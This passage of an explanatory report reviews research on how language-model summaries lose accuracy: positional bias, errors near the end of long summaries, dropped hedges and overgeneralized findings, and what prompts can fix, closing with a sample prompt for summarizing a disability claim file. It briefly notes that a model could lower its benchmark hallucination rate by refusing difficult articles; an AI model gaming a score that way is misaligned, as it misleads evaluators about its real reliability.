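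The remedies did little. Telling GPT-4o to focus on the top or bottom documents often helped with those documents, but the same instruction for the middle was unreliable, and on PubMed the instruction to focus on the top worked best for the middle document. Merging in levels, updating a running summary, and combining summaries made from every possible order of the documents all gave less faithful results than the plain prompt. The running summary tended to stay focused on the first document or shift to the last. However, these inputs would have fitted easily into one window, so the experiment shows the harm from merging when it is unnecessary.

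Newer models show much less positional bias when they have to find a single fact. In *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) gave models a question and 20 documents, only one of which contained the answer, and moved that document through five positions. In English, the accuracy gap between the best and worst positions was 2.1 points for GPT-5.2 and 2.7 for DeepSeek-V4, compared with 6.8 for the very small Qwen3-1.7B. An earlier study had found a drop of more than 20 points for GPT-3.5. Most of the accuracy curves still had a slight U-shape, but letting DeepSeek's models reason at length before answering flattened their curves. *Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling* (2026) also cites work that found only marginal bias in practical retrieval systems.

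The total length of the input may still matter. In *Highlight-Then-Summarize* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 correctly answered 98.9% of questions about documents of up to 20,000 tokens, but only 78.3% about documents of more than 40,000. When the long document was replaced with a summary written for the question, the model got 95.7% right, so the questions themselves were not too hard. However, the 78.3% and 95.7% figures fit a group of only 23 questions, in which case they differ by four answers.

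In both experiments, the model was given a question, which narrowed what it had to find. A request to summarize a file provides much less guidance. The evidence for a U-shape in summaries comes from models such as GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1. The newer results on questions give reason to expect a weaker effect today, but they do not measure it in summaries.

### Errors toward the end of the summary

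In *Hallucinate at the Last in Long Response Generation*, Yang, Yoon and colleagues (2025) found that errors also gather in the last part of the summary itself. Belem and colleagues had noticed the same pattern in multi-document summaries. Yang and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B, Mistral 7B and GPT-4o mini on Wikipedia articles of 1,000 to 8,000 tokens. They also tested Llama on scientific papers, medical papers and government reports. They asked for short summaries of 100 to 200 words and long ones of about 30% of the source's length, up to 2,000 words. The models often wrote less than requested. For 7,000-token articles, the long summaries averaged 750 to 925 words.

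The researchers split each summary into single facts, scored how well the source supported each one, and compared the score for the last fifth of the summary with the average for the first four fifths. In long summaries of 8,000-token articles, the last fifth scored 9 to 11 points lower for Llama and GPT-4o mini and about 5.5 points lower for Qwen and Mistral. At several other input lengths, Mistral's last fifth scored no lower than the rest.

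Yang and colleagues conclude that scores drop more toward the end of long summaries, where some fall below 0.6 by the 45th sentence. Their figures only partly support this, and scores also dropped toward the end of short summaries. Averaged over all eight input lengths, the drop was larger in long summaries than in short ones for Llama (about 8 points versus 7) and Qwen (7 versus 5), but smaller for GPT-4o mini (8 versus 10) and Mistral (1 versus 5).

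They considered two explanations. One is that all summaries end with less important and less reliable material, but human-written news summaries dipped in the middle and recovered at the end, so this can't fully explain the problem. The other is that the model increasingly relies on what it has already written instead of on the source. The evidence for this comes from attention weights, the numbers inside a model that determine how strongly tokens influence one another. In Llama, the weights for the last sentence were nearly four times those for the first or middle sentence, while in Mistral, which mostly lacks the problem, all three were similar. This fits the second explanation, but a difference between two models cannot establish a cause.

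The researchers also tried four remedies on long summaries of 7,000-token articles:

| Method | Score of last fifth | Drop from the rest, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B alone | 0.64 | 10.3 |
| Chunk summaries, then merging | 0.75 | 2.0 |
| Training on long outputs (LongWriter) | 0.70 | 6.5 |
| Attention to selected parts of the input only (MInference) | 0.69 | 7.0 |
| Word choice weighted toward the source (AdaCAD) | 0.64 | 15.8 |

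AdaCAD had the largest drop because it made the earlier parts more faithful but left the ending as it was. Merging worked best here, although it made summaries less faithful in Wan and colleagues' experiments. The two results are compatible. Merging shortens each piece of writing, which helps if long output is the problem, but it also adds steps in which details can change, which hurts if long output isn't the problem. The drop in faithfulness at the end is a reason to check the last paragraphs of a long summary with extra care, but all four models are small and date from 2024 or earlier, so the result doesn't measure how current frontier models behave.

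### Length, density and number of documents

"Accuracy falls with length" can mean several things. The input may be long, the summary may be long, the text may be dense with points that matter, or the facts may lie in many separate documents. Experiments often change several of these together:

| Study | What the researchers varied | What else changed |
|---|---|---|
| Wan and colleagues, adding documents one by one | Number of documents | Length of the input |
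| Yang and colleagues, long summaries | Length of the input | Length of the summary |
| Dou and colleagues | Length of the case | Amount to report; for small windows, how much text the researchers cut |
| *Highlight-Then-Summarize* | Length of the document | The questions |
| Li and colleagues | Position of one document | Nothing |
| Jeong and colleagues, testing length limits | Space for the summary | Nothing |

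When Wan and colleagues added documents to scientific and medical papers, faithfulness fell and then rose again. They attribute the rise to a shift of focus toward the end of the input, but the numbers of documents and words grew together, so either could be responsible. The short summaries in Yang and colleagues' study are better for judging the effect of input length, because the requested summary length stayed the same as the input grew. The researchers saw little effect of input length on the drop in faithfulness at the end of summaries. In their figures, however, the drop for Llama and GPT-4o mini was nearly 4 points larger with inputs of 5,000 to 8,000 tokens than with inputs of 1,000 to 4,000.

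Allowing a longer summary reduced omissions for Jeong and colleagues, but it does not always help. *Rate-distortion Assessment for Hierarchical Content Summarization* (2026) measures how well a model can answer questions about a document from its summary. Small models such as GPT-5 nano did about as well as larger ones in summaries of under 300 words, but beyond 500 words they made poor use of the extra space. Inconsistent or invented statements in the longer summaries may have led the question-answering model to make errors.

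Lack of space does not seem to explain what newer models leave out either. Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues (2026), in *Summarization is Not Dead Yet*, compared human-written summaries with those of five models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on novels, news, scientific material and EU laws. Human raters scored the human-written summaries 0.17 to 0.51 points higher on a five-point scale for informativeness and faithfulness, although the models used more words relative to the source. The models also followed the order of the source more closely, while people reorganized the material. The study did not examine which parts of the source the models neglected.

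For the claim file, the density of new information may matter more than the number of pages. If half of the 300 pages repeat earlier visits, the file contains less to report than a 150-page contract in which every clause is new. A length limit based on page count would not account for this. Before writing any prose, the system can fill in a checklist of what the examiner must know, working directly from the pages. A point that occurs only once, such as the two weeks of work, then has a separate entry.

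## How summaries lose the source's hedges and limits

A checklist entry can record a finding but omit the source's uncertainty about it. If the entry for page 88 of the claim file reads "fracture" where the radiologist wrote "possible fracture", the system has found the right page and finding, but every later step will treat the fracture as established. An entry can also omit a limit, for example by recording a six-week lifting restriction without its end date.

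### From "possible pneumonia" to "pneumonia"

Hedges are easy to lose because a sentence is usually complete without them. Suppose a hospital note reads "Shadow in the left lung, possibly pneumonia. Started antibiotics." A model shortening this note can simply drop "possibly". Listing pneumonia under "Diagnoses" can have the same effect, since a reader will take anything listed there to be a diagnosis. The model can also lose the hedge by joining the two sentences into "She received antibiotics for pneumonia", which mentions the illness only as the reason for the treatment and leaves no natural place for the doubt. Sometimes the doubt is in a separate sentence, such as the radiologist's advice to get an MRI, and is lost when the model cuts that sentence.

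A model can drop a hedge even when it isn't asked to shorten the text. In *From 'May' to 'Is'*, Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked Qwen3 8B, a small open model, to paraphrase a sentence from a radiology report. The sentence named a chronic lung disease as one possible explanation for extra space behind the breastbone, but the paraphrase said the disease was the cause.

### Measuring what survives

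*Aligning Uncertainty* (Kolagar and Zarcone, 2024) was an early attempt to measure how much of a source's uncertainty reaches the summary. The researchers had GPT-4 summarize 150 articles from an education news site and a self-help blog, then identify the expressions of uncertainty in both the articles and the summaries. GPT-4 sorted these into five types, including lack of knowledge ("It may be raining"), belief ("He believes that the Earth is flat") and condition ("If it rains, we'll stay in"). For each summary clause containing such an expression, a program found the most similar passage in the article and checked it for an expression of the same type. About 67% of the expressions in the summaries had a match. The number of matched expressions was only 49% of the number in the article passages that the summaries drew on.

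These figures are rough. When two linguists reviewed 15 articles, they found only 58.8% of GPT-4's marking correct. After learning from their corrections, GPT-4 was 80.4% accurate, but on only two new articles. A match is also weak evidence of equal strength, because "may" and "probably" belong to the same type.

Du and colleagues measure strength with five levels of certainty. They used fixed rules to extract 9,184 cue-target pairs from 1,200 clinical documents, 200 each of six kinds, such as radiology findings and pathology reports. They did not use a language model for this step because the same kind of system would then have both produced the reference answers and been tested against them.

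Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5 and gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, then rewrote the documents as brief handoff summaries for the next clinician and as plain-language versions for the patient. Each task had a plain prompt and a "guarded" one, with added instructions to use only the source, preserve its meaning and level of detail, and not turn hedged statements into definite ones.

Du and colleagues use five metrics. The first is a share of all the pairs in the source, and the other four are shares of the targets that the model kept. The table gives the results for Gemini's handoff summaries:

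| Metric | What it counts | Plain prompt | Guarded prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target retained rate | Targets that appear in the output at all | 50.0% | 62.5% |
| Uncertainty retained rate | Kept targets with the same level as in the source | 45.6% | 62.5% |
| Certainty assertion rate | Kept targets that lost their cue and became definite statements | 38.1% | 23.6% |
| Partial certainty rate | Kept targets that moved toward certainty but stayed hedged | 5.0% | 3.5% |
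| Over-hedging rate | Kept targets that became less certain | 2.2% | 2.0% |

The other models performed similarly. Under plain prompts, summaries preserved the level for 34% to 46% of the kept targets and turned 38% to 45% into definite statements. The guarded prompt improved results for every combination of model and task by 7 to 19 percentage points, but the best result was only 62.5%.

The second metric alone makes the summaries look more faithful than they are, because it ignores the source statements that the model dropped. Multiplying the first two metrics gives the share of all source statements that the summaries preserved intact. For Gemini's summaries under the plain prompt, this is 0.500 × 0.456, or about 23 in 100. Another 50 were missing and 19 had become definite. With the guarded prompt, about 39 in 100 were intact, 38 were missing and 15 had become definite. The patient versions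 were worse. Claude Haiku 4.5's patient versions preserved only 11 in 100 statements intact under the plain prompt, and patients are less able than clinicians to notice that a hedge is missing.

### How far to trust these figures

Of every 100 statements, 77 counted as missing, but not all of these are errors. A handoff summary should leave out much of the source, including many of the conditions that the doctors looked for and did not find. Such negations ("no evidence of pneumonia") make up 3,233 of the 9,184 pairs, or 35%. Some statements may also count as missing because only the wording changed, for example if a summary replaces "no pneumonia" with "clear lungs".

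The negations affect the second metric too, because "no pneumonia" is a firm statement with no hedge to lose. Du and colleagues give no separate rates for the five levels. If Gemini's plain summaries mentioned negated findings as often as others and always kept the "no", the overall figure of 45.6% would mean that only about 16% of the hedged findings kept their level. The real figure is unknown, but results for hedges alone could be considerably worse than the average.

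Errors in the labels probably lower the models' scores. Two of the researchers checked 891 pairs and found 82% correct, so even a perfect summarizer might score only about 82%. The boundary between levels is also unclear in places. For example, the published lists put "possible" and "could be" under different levels. The four rates for kept targets add up to only 84% to 93%, which leaves some targets unaccounted for. These problems are not enough to explain a score of 45.6%, but because of them, differences of a few points between models mean little.

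Du and colleagues favored documents with many levels of uncertainty, so a model would have fewer chances to make this kind of error with an ordinary record. The three models they tested were also relatively small or cheap, and dated from 2025.

### Recognizing a hedge and keeping it

The models might drop hedges because they do not recognize them. To test this, Du and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Flash definitions of the levels and 500 short passages, 100 for each level, and asked it to classify the target in each passage. It chose the right level 78.4% of the time, which may be close to the highest possible score given the errors in the labels. It did best on negations and worst on "possible", which it had to distinguish from "probable".

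The same model kept the right level for only 45.6% of the targets in its plain summaries. The two figures are not strictly comparable, since the classification test singled out one target at a time and used equal numbers from each level. Still, the gap suggests that recognition is not the main problem. A summary prompt calls for concise, professional writing but includes no instruction to treat "possible" as more important than other short words. The improvement under the guarded prompt supports this explanation, but that prompt also called for more detail, so the hedging instruction may not account for all of the improvement.

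It is less clear why models favor certainty. Du and colleagues suggest that models learned this from training text in which writers had removed hedges for simplicity. Another possibility is that people who rate answers during training prefer confident ones. Belem and colleagues tested a third idea, that a model strengthens the claims it believes, and found almost no relation between a model's view of a scientific claim and how it changed the claim's certainty.

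### Tests on 2026 models

Belem and colleagues also tested newer and larger models. They gave the models 397 sentences reporting scientific findings and 800 sentences from radiology reports to paraphrase, rewrite as news or simplify for patients. A language model, GPT-5.4 mini, then judged whether the original or the new version sounded more certain. It received each pair in both orders, with neither text labeled as the original.

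| Model | News version: more certain | News version: less certain | Radiology paraphrase: more certain | Radiology paraphrase: less certain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 15.1% | 31.0% | 16.2% | 2.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 31.7% | 24.0% | 17.4% | 10.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 49.9% | 19.6% | 15.5% | 3.1% |

Newer models still change the certainty of claims, but whether they strengthen or weaken them depends on the model and the task. GPT-5.4 weakened scientific claims twice as often as it strengthened them, but when it changed the certainty of radiology sentences, it usually strengthened them. Larger models were not reliably better. On radiology paraphrases, GPT-5.4 changed the certainty in 19.0% of cases and the smaller GPT-5.4 mini in 11.1%.

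On 240 pairs, the judge agreed with the average of 129 human raters more closely than a typical rater did (a correlation of 0.47 compared with 0.34), which gives some support for using it. But the raters agreed only weakly with one another, so some of the smaller shifts in the table are matters of opinion.

In whole radiology reports, the same researchers found changed certainty in only 2% to 5% of the sentences they could match, using five mostly smaller models. In Du and colleagues' study, 38% to 45% of targets became definite. Much of the difference probably comes from what each study counted. Most sentences in a radiology report are plain descriptions that express no uncertainty, whereas Du and colleagues counted only findings with a cue. The tasks also differed, since a paraphrase or simplified version has room for every sentence, unlike a summary. When Belem and colleagues looked only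 at single, uncertain radiology sentences, models made 25% to 30% of them more certain. The rate for uncertain findings is the relevant one for a reader of the claim file.

Academic abstracts fared worse than radiology reports. When the five models worked on 500 whole abstracts, in tasks that included summarizing, they changed the certainty of 15% to 25% of the matched claims. They raised certainty 3 to 11 times as often as they lowered it. These results are provisional because the researchers did not check the whole-document version of their judge against human ratings.

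### From one sample to a general truth

A summary can also keep every "may" and still say too much, by extending a result beyond the people, period or dose that the study covered. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, examined 4,900 summaries of scientific abstracts and articles by ten models, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to ChatGPT-4.5 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They looked for three kinds of broad conclusion:

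- A generic, which is a statement about a whole category without a number or a word such as "some". "Parental warmth is protective" is an example.
- A result in the present tense. One abstract reported that drinking coffee "did not result in" significantly more extra heartbeats, and ChatGPT-3.5 wrote that coffee "does not significantly increase" them.
- A recommendation. One abstract described its results as supporting the Mediterranean diet for preventing further heart disease, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote that the diet "should be considered as a preferred dietary approach".

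A single summary can omit several of the source's limits. One abstract reported that dulaglutide, at either of two weekly doses, controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. Llama 3.3 70B's summary called the drug "an effective and safe treatment option" for such patients. It omitted the doses, the period and the comparison with a placebo, and added the claim that the drug is safe.

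Peters and Chin-Yee compared the models with people on 100 medical articles that experts had summarized for *NEJM Journal Watch*, a digest for doctors. The experts' summaries were not significantly more likely than the articles to contain a broad conclusion, but those by GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek were. The odds of a broad conclusion were 4.85 times as high in the models' summaries as in the experts'. Odds are the number of summaries with a broad conclusion divided by the number without one, so this does not mean that broad conclusions were 4.85 times as common. If 40 of 100 expert summaries contained one, for example, the same ratio would mean about 76 of 100 for the models. The experts were writing for other doctors, and journalists or press officers might have done worse.

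Claude's summaries of abstracts were not significantly broader than the originals, while Llama 3.3 70B's were far broader. Several models that were new in early 2025 did worse than older ones.

### Temperature and accuracy prompts

Temperature is a setting that controls how random a model's choice of words is. At 0, the model always takes the most probable next word. Peters and Chin-Yee found that the odds of a broad conclusion were 76% lower at 0 than at 0.7, and they recommend a low setting. But Belem and colleagues found that their five models distorted the certainty of claims more often at 0, mostly by overstating it. The studies used different models and measured different things, so both results may be right. A low temperature therefore does not reliably prevent overstatement in general.

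DeepSeek's summaries contained broad conclusions more often when the prompt asked for accuracy. Peters and Chin-Yee compared a simple request for a summary with one that also told the model not to introduce inaccuracies. Of the 100 medical abstracts they used, 20 already contained a broad conclusion. Among DeepSeek's summaries, 46 did with the simple prompt and 87 with the accuracy prompt, so the excess over the abstracts rose from 26 percentage points to 67. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the excess fell from 11 points to 4. That difference of seven summaries could be chance, but DeepSeek's increase is too large to dismiss.

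Peters and Chin-Yee compare this to how people think of something more when they try not to, but say the idea is untested. A simpler explanation is that the prompt did not name the error. "Dulaglutide is effective" is not obviously inaccurate, so a model can follow the instruction and still write it. The guarded prompt in Du and colleagues' study did name the error, and helped all three models.

Belem and colleagues found that telling models to preserve the meaning and not to hallucinate did not remove their bias toward certainty. Adding an instruction to preserve certainty largely removed the bias, but the models still changed the certainty of about 40% of the scientific sentences, weakening claims about as often as they strengthened them. The average certainty was therefore closer to the source's, but individual sentences were still unreliable.

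### When a broader statement is an error

In the blog post *AI Overgeneralizes Science*, Grawitch objects that Peters and Chin-Yee measured changes in wording, not exaggeration. For example, "The treatment reduces anxiety" may be a reasonable inference from a study in which it reduced anxiety. He argues that abstracts are deliberately cautious and that readers expect a summary to interpret somewhat, much as authors do in discussion sections. He also ran the prompts on Peters and Chin-Yee's own article with ChatGPT 5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the same kinds of generalization did not reliably appear, though he acknowledges that he tested only one article.

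Peters and Chin-Yee had already conceded part of this. They accept that generic and present-tense statements can be justified and help make science understandable. They checked summaries against the source text and did not judge whether the evidence supported the broader claims. They argue that a person who asks only for a summary should get the scope that the source gives. They are right under the definition of faithfulness used here, because a result in one sample does not entail the same result for everyone. But their figures are counts of unfaithful wording, so they don't show how many statements were false or harmful.

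The wording affects readers. Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2026), in *Generics in science communication*, showed 432 people 18 research conclusions in different wordings. Laypeople took generic conclusions to apply to more people than psychologists and biomedical researchers did. ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1 answered the same questions and rated the generic conclusions as broader still. When asked how best to report a solid finding from one study, 64% of the people chose "This study suggests that" and only 6% chose the bare generic. ChatGPT-5 chose the bare generic in 52% of its answers. If models rate a generic as the clearest way to report a finding, they will tend to use it for readers who are especially likely to overinterpret it.

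Abstracts also may not be the most cautious part of a paper. Thelwall (2026), in *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?*, had gpt-oss-120b rate how strongly about 14,000 articles from eight journals stated their main result in each section. In six of the journals, the claim was weakest in the discussion. Only the humanities and social science journals showed little difference between sections. One model did all the rating, without human checks, and all the journals came from one publisher. The finding also concerns certainty, not scope, so authors might still generalize more widely in their discussions, as Grawitch says, while hedging more. A model that can read only the abstract because the article is behind a paywall may therefore write a summary that is faithful to the abstract but states the result with more certainty than the full paper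 does.

Grawitch's defense is weaker for the claim file. An examiner does not want a summary that turns what a doctor allowed for six weeks into a statement of what the claimant can do in general, because drawing that inference is the examiner's job.

### Repeated summarizing

When a system merges summaries or updates them chunk by chunk, a hedge can be lost at each step. Belem and colleagues had models paraphrase their own output five times. Nearly all the change in certainty came in the first round for scientific findings, but it kept building up for radiology sentences. Claude Haiku 4.5 had made 20% of the radiology sentences more certain after one round and 40% after five. These sentences contained about three times as many uncertainty markers per 100 words as the scientific findings, so more markers were left to lose after each round.

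Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026), in *Lost Before Translation*, ran much longer chains. They gave Gemini 3.0 Flash an invented 195-word news article and told it to pass on the important parts, then gave the result to a fresh copy of the model with the same instruction, repeating this for 100 steps. The city's name survived in every chain, but half of the hedged statements were gone after one step. The article contained only two hedged statements, so the exact rate means little. Other details that help a reader judge a claim, such as quotations and percentages, also disappeared within a few steps.

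Repetition can also make a text less certain. In a second experiment, Ghafouri and Ferrara started with ten versions of a passage on artificial sweeteners, from extremely tentative to absolutely certain. After 100 steps, all ten were close to a moderate 4.4 on a scale from 0 to 10. A radiologist's "possible" and a surgeon's "definitely" could therefore end up sounding similar. *LLM as a Broken Telephone* (2025), which mainly studied chains of translations, found that distortion often grew as researchers added languages or models to the chain.

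People who read the final texts from Ghafouri and Ferrara's chains found them more credible and polished than the originals but remembered fewer of the facts. A reader is therefore unlikely to notice the loss from the summary alone. A system that works in several steps can reduce the risk by storing the radiologist's exact words with the finding and writing the final sentence from them, so that "possible" could be dropped in only one rewriting.

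## What prompts can and cannot do

A system that stores the radiologist's exact words still needs an instruction to use them. That instruction goes into the prompt, the text that a user or developer sends to the model along with the document. Changing a prompt takes very little effort, so it is usually the first fix people try.

### A published prompt, line by line

Vectara, a company that sells software for detecting hallucinations, publishes the prompt it uses to rank models. Each model summarizes more than 7,700 articles of up to 32,000 tokens, from fields such as law, medicine and finance. Vectara didn't write the prompt to help an examiner, but the prompt contains many of the usual instructions.

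| Instruction | Error it addresses | What it leaves untouched |
|---|---|---|
| Write a "concise and factual summary" | None in particular | Whether "factual" means true to the passage or true of the world |
| Use "only the information in the given passage", without "internal knowledge" | Additions, such as the purpose of gabapentin | Misreadings of the passage; omissions |
| "Do not infer" | Unsupported conclusions, such as "tests confirmed these limits" | Conflicts, which appear only when someone compares pages |
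| No "preamble or explanation" | Stray text around the summary | Gaps and doubtful readings, which now have no place for a note |
| No more than 20% of the original length | Wordiness | The choice of what to keep |
| "Maintain the tone of the passage" | Changes of style | Lost hedges |
| Reply with a fixed refusal if the text is missing, unreadable, irrelevant or insufficient | Invented summaries of text that never arrived | Partial gaps, such as the missing Appendix C |

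The instruction about tone comes closest to protecting hedges, but a summary can keep the source's tone and still drop its uncertainty. "The patient has a fractured vertebra" is as clinical as "possible fracture". The length rule barely constrains the summary of the claim file, since 20% of 120,000 words is 24,000 words. It limits the summary of a 100-word radiology report to 20 words, which makes "possible" an easy word to cut.

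The refusal line allows the model to decline, which matters because strict format rules made GPT-5.2 much more likely to answer without the necessary input. But the model must either summarize the whole text or refuse it. An examiner would not want the model to refuse a 300-page file because one appendix is missing, but a model that summarizes the file has no instruction to mention the missing appendix. Vectara reports refusals separately and leaves them out of the hallucination rate, so a model can lower its hallucination rate by refusing difficult articles, but its answer rate will also fall.

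These rules clearly target only two of the seven problems in the bad summary of the claim file: the drug's purpose and the invented test results. No rule covers conflicting dates, time limits or the difference between what the claimant said and what a doctor found.

### Forbidding inference

The instruction "Do not infer" can also do harm. Google Cloud warns in its guide to prompting Gemini 3 that such a broad ban may stop a model from doing basic arithmetic or combining information from different parts of a document. It recommends allowing calculations and deductions from the supplied text and forbidding only outside information. In the claim file, for example, neither page 4 nor page 61 mentions a conflict over the date of the fall, so a model can report one only by inferring it.

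The same guide nevertheless includes a sample prompt that forbids all inference, which Google offers for cases where the supplied text contradicts what the model learned in training. The sample also instructs the model to treat any detail absent from the text as "completely untruthful". That would be dangerous with a claim file, because a claimant may be depressed even if the file never mentions it.

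### What the developers advise

Anthropic, Google and OpenAI disagree about where instructions should go. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices*, which covers models up to Claude Fable 5.2, recommends putting long documents first and the question after them. Google gives the same advice and adds that prohibitions should come last, because Gemini 3 may ignore them if they appear too early in a complex prompt. OpenAI's *Using GPT-4.1* recommends putting the instructions both before and after the document, or before it if they appear only once.

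Models may differ in where instructions work best, but developers publish little evidence. OpenAI reports that its arrangement performed better, without giving figures. In October 2025, Anthropic reported that placing the question last improved results by up to 30% in tests, but its current guide gives no number. OpenAI's newest guide, *Using GPT-6.2*, has no section on long documents. Repeating a short set of instructions before and after the document is a reasonable default, since it adds only a few words.

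There is more agreement about what prompts should ask for. For documents of more than 20,000 tokens, Anthropic's *Reduce hallucinations* recommends having the model copy out relevant passages first and explicitly allowing it to say that information is missing. For inputs above about 10,000 tokens, OpenAI's *GPT-5.2 Prompting Guide* (Singh and Okcular, 2025) suggests having the model outline the relevant sections before it answers. The answer should then name the section behind each claim and quote or paraphrase details such as dates and thresholds. When the model fills in a form, the guide recommends that it leave a field empty if the source lacks the information, and that it check the source again for missed entries.

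Google warns that a model sometimes stops searching after the first relevant match. In the claim file, such a model would find March 3 on page 4 and never reach March 13. Google suggests beginning the question with a phrase such as "Based on the entire document above". When the information may not exist, it recommends having the model confirm that it is there before answering. An examiner could ask whether the file contains anything on mental health before requesting a summary of that material.

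Some vendor guidance on temperature conflicts with the research. Peters and Chin-Yee recommend a low temperature, but Google strongly advises leaving Gemini 3 at 1.0 because lower values may cause repetition or worse reasoning. OpenAI tells developers to omit the setting for GPT-6.2.

### Quoting first and checking afterwards

Multi-step prompting divides the work so that the model does not have to find, judge and compress the evidence all at once. Anthropic describes one method that starts with quotations and another that checks a finished draft. Together they make this procedure:

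1. The model copies the relevant passages word for word and numbers them, or states that it found none.
2. It writes the summary from those passages alone and cites them by number.
3. It goes through the draft claim by claim and looks for a passage in the document that supports each one.
4. It deletes any claim without support and leaves empty brackets in its place.

For page 88, the first step should copy the radiologist's whole sentence, including "possible". The writing step then uses that sentence instead of the full 300 pages. If the model copies only "fracture of a vertebra", the hedge is lost before the writing step begins. Passages the model does not copy cannot reach the summary either, so the method can reduce additions but increase omissions. The brackets at least show the reader where the model removed something.

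The model can also check a draft by turning the draft's claims into questions and answering them from the source. Asking "Did she fall on March 13?" can lead the model to say yes because page 61 supports that date, while asking "When did she fall?" gives it a reason to look for every date in the file. The model should answer without seeing the draft, since it might otherwise repeat the draft's mistake. It then compares the answers with the draft and revises any sentence that does not match.

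Anthropic's *Prompt engineering for Claude's long context window* (2023) measured how much older models improved when they quoted the document before answering. The researchers cut a government record into sections, had Claude write multiple-choice questions about each one, and joined random sections into documents of roughly 70,000 to 95,000 tokens. With a plain prompt, Claude 2 answered 93.9% of the questions correctly. When the prompt asked for quotations first and included worked examples about other parts of the same document, it answered 96.1% correctly, with about a third fewer errors.

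The examples may account for part of that gain. But in tests on a smaller model, Claude Instant 1.2, adding quotations helped in every direct comparison, though it made the model slightly slower. Accuracy sometimes fell when the answer was near the end of the document, possibly because the examples separated it from the question. The experiment tested how well a model finds one fact to answer a specific question, not whether a summary keeps the source's hedges or includes the right points.

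The quotations a model provides can be false. In 2024, Anthropic warned that Claude was more likely to invent them when the document was shorter than 300 words, as a doctor's letter might be. Software can compare each quotation with the source, which is more reliable than asking the model whether it copied correctly.

Checking uses more tokens than quoting. The model can quote and write in one request, so it reads the claim file's 156,000 tokens once. Checking 30 claims in separate requests, each with the whole file, then adds another 4.7 million tokens. Checking them all in one request uses far fewer, but the model has to keep track of 30 searches at once. Sending only the pages cited in the summary uses fewer still, but the check would miss March 3 if the summary cited only page 61.

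### Fewer errors by writing less

A prompt can make a summary more faithful just by making the model write less. *Applicability of Large Language Models and Generative Models for Legal Case Judgement* (Deroy, Ghosh and Ghosh, 2024) tested this on Indian and UK Supreme Court judgments by adding an instruction to write complete sentences and another that read "Do not have hallucinations and inconsistencies in your summary."

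The average number of named entities, such as people and organizations, in ChatGPT's summaries fell from 16.5 to 13.9. On the Indian judgments, the share of named entities that also appeared in the judgment rose from 90.1% to 91.7%, and the share of numbers that did so rose from 95.6% to 97.9%. Overlap with the summaries written by legal experts fell by almost a third on one measure.

If these averages describe the same summaries, each summary lost on average about two names that were in the judgment and half a name that was not. That trade-off is poor if the missing names are parties or judges, but harmless if they are incidental. The models are now old, so these figures are mainly useful as a warning that a higher share of supported names does not show that the model became better at reading.

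Deroy and colleagues also tried correcting the summaries with a program that replaced each name or number missing from the judgment with the most similar one in it. In one summary, it correctly changed 26,500 rupees to 29,500. The consistency scores rose, but the scores for names and numbers were bound to rise because every replacement came from the judgment. When the program picks the wrong replacement, the error becomes harder to find. In a summary of the claim file, for example, the number in an invented limit of 30 pounds could become "20", taken from the twenty minutes that the claimant can sit.

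A length limit is a more direct way to make a model write less. Alotaibi, Mughus and Ahmed (2026), in *A Red Teaming Framework for Large Language Models*, had models summarize 100 Arabic articles, first freely and then in at most 50 words. Five model judges compared the summaries with the articles. The share of unfaithful verdicts fell from 7.20% to 5.04%, a relative drop of 30%.

The breakdown by judge gives a different picture. Six models wrote the free summaries but only five wrote the short ones. For the same five models, the figures are:

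| Judge | No limit | 50-word limit |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 13.4% | 2.2% |
| ALLaM | 3.2% | 3.2% |
| Claude 3.5 | 1.2% | 0.6% |
| GPT-4o | 0.8% | 1.0% |
| Jais-70B | 17.8% | 18.2% |
| Average | 7.28% | 5.04% |

Without Llama's judgments, the average was 5.75% both with and without the limit, so the drop may reflect a change in how that one judge treated short summaries. Even a real drop would not show that the models had become more careful, because a shorter summary contains fewer statements that could be wrong, as Alotaibi and colleagues acknowledge. They did not directly test how useful the short summaries were. For the claim file, a 50-word limit would leave no room for most of the page numbers and attributions that made the careful summary better.

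### Why an instruction may fail

A model can recognize an error and still make it, as Gemini 2.5 Flash did with hedges in Du and colleagues' study. One likely reason is that the instruction to be brief conflicts with the instruction to keep hedges. Brevity applies to every sentence, but only a few contain a hedge that must be kept. Dropping a word like "possible" helps meet the length limit and leaves the text fluent.

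A general request for accuracy, like the one that did not help DeepSeek in Peters and Chin-Yee's experiment, doesn't specify what the model should do differently. An instruction such as "Keep any word of doubt next to the finding it belongs to" is more specific because it identifies which words to preserve.

Even a fairly specific check can look for the wrong thing. Singh and Okcular suggest that, for legal and other high-risk answers, the model should reread its text for unsupported numbers and overly strong words such as "always" and "guaranteed", then soften them. This check would miss "She fractured a vertebra" in a summary of a source that reports only a possible fracture, because the sentence contains no such word. A model that softens statements without rereading the source may also weaken a firm finding of "no fracture".

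### A prompt for the claim file

The following prompt would come after the file, with the page numbers included in the text:

> The text above is a disability claim file. An examiner will use your summary to judge the evidence and decide what to request. First, copy the sentences that bear on each of these topics, with page numbers: the accident, diagnoses and scans, treatment, physical limits, work since the accident, mental health. Continue to the end of the file even after you find a match. If you find nothing on a topic, write "nothing found in the pages supplied". Next, list any passages that disagree about a date, dose, limit or period of work, any document the file mentions but does not include, and any reading the scanning software marked as doubtful. Then write a summary of up to 250 words from these lists, with a page number for every statement. Keep words of doubt next to the findings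 they qualify. Keep time limits, and name the person who gave each opinion or account. Where passages disagree, report both. Mention missing documents and doubtful readings that could affect the decision. Finally, turn each statement into an open question, such as "When did she fall?", and answer it from the whole file. Correct the summary where the answers differ, and list anything you removed. You may compare passages and calculate dates, but add nothing from outside the file, including what a drug is for.

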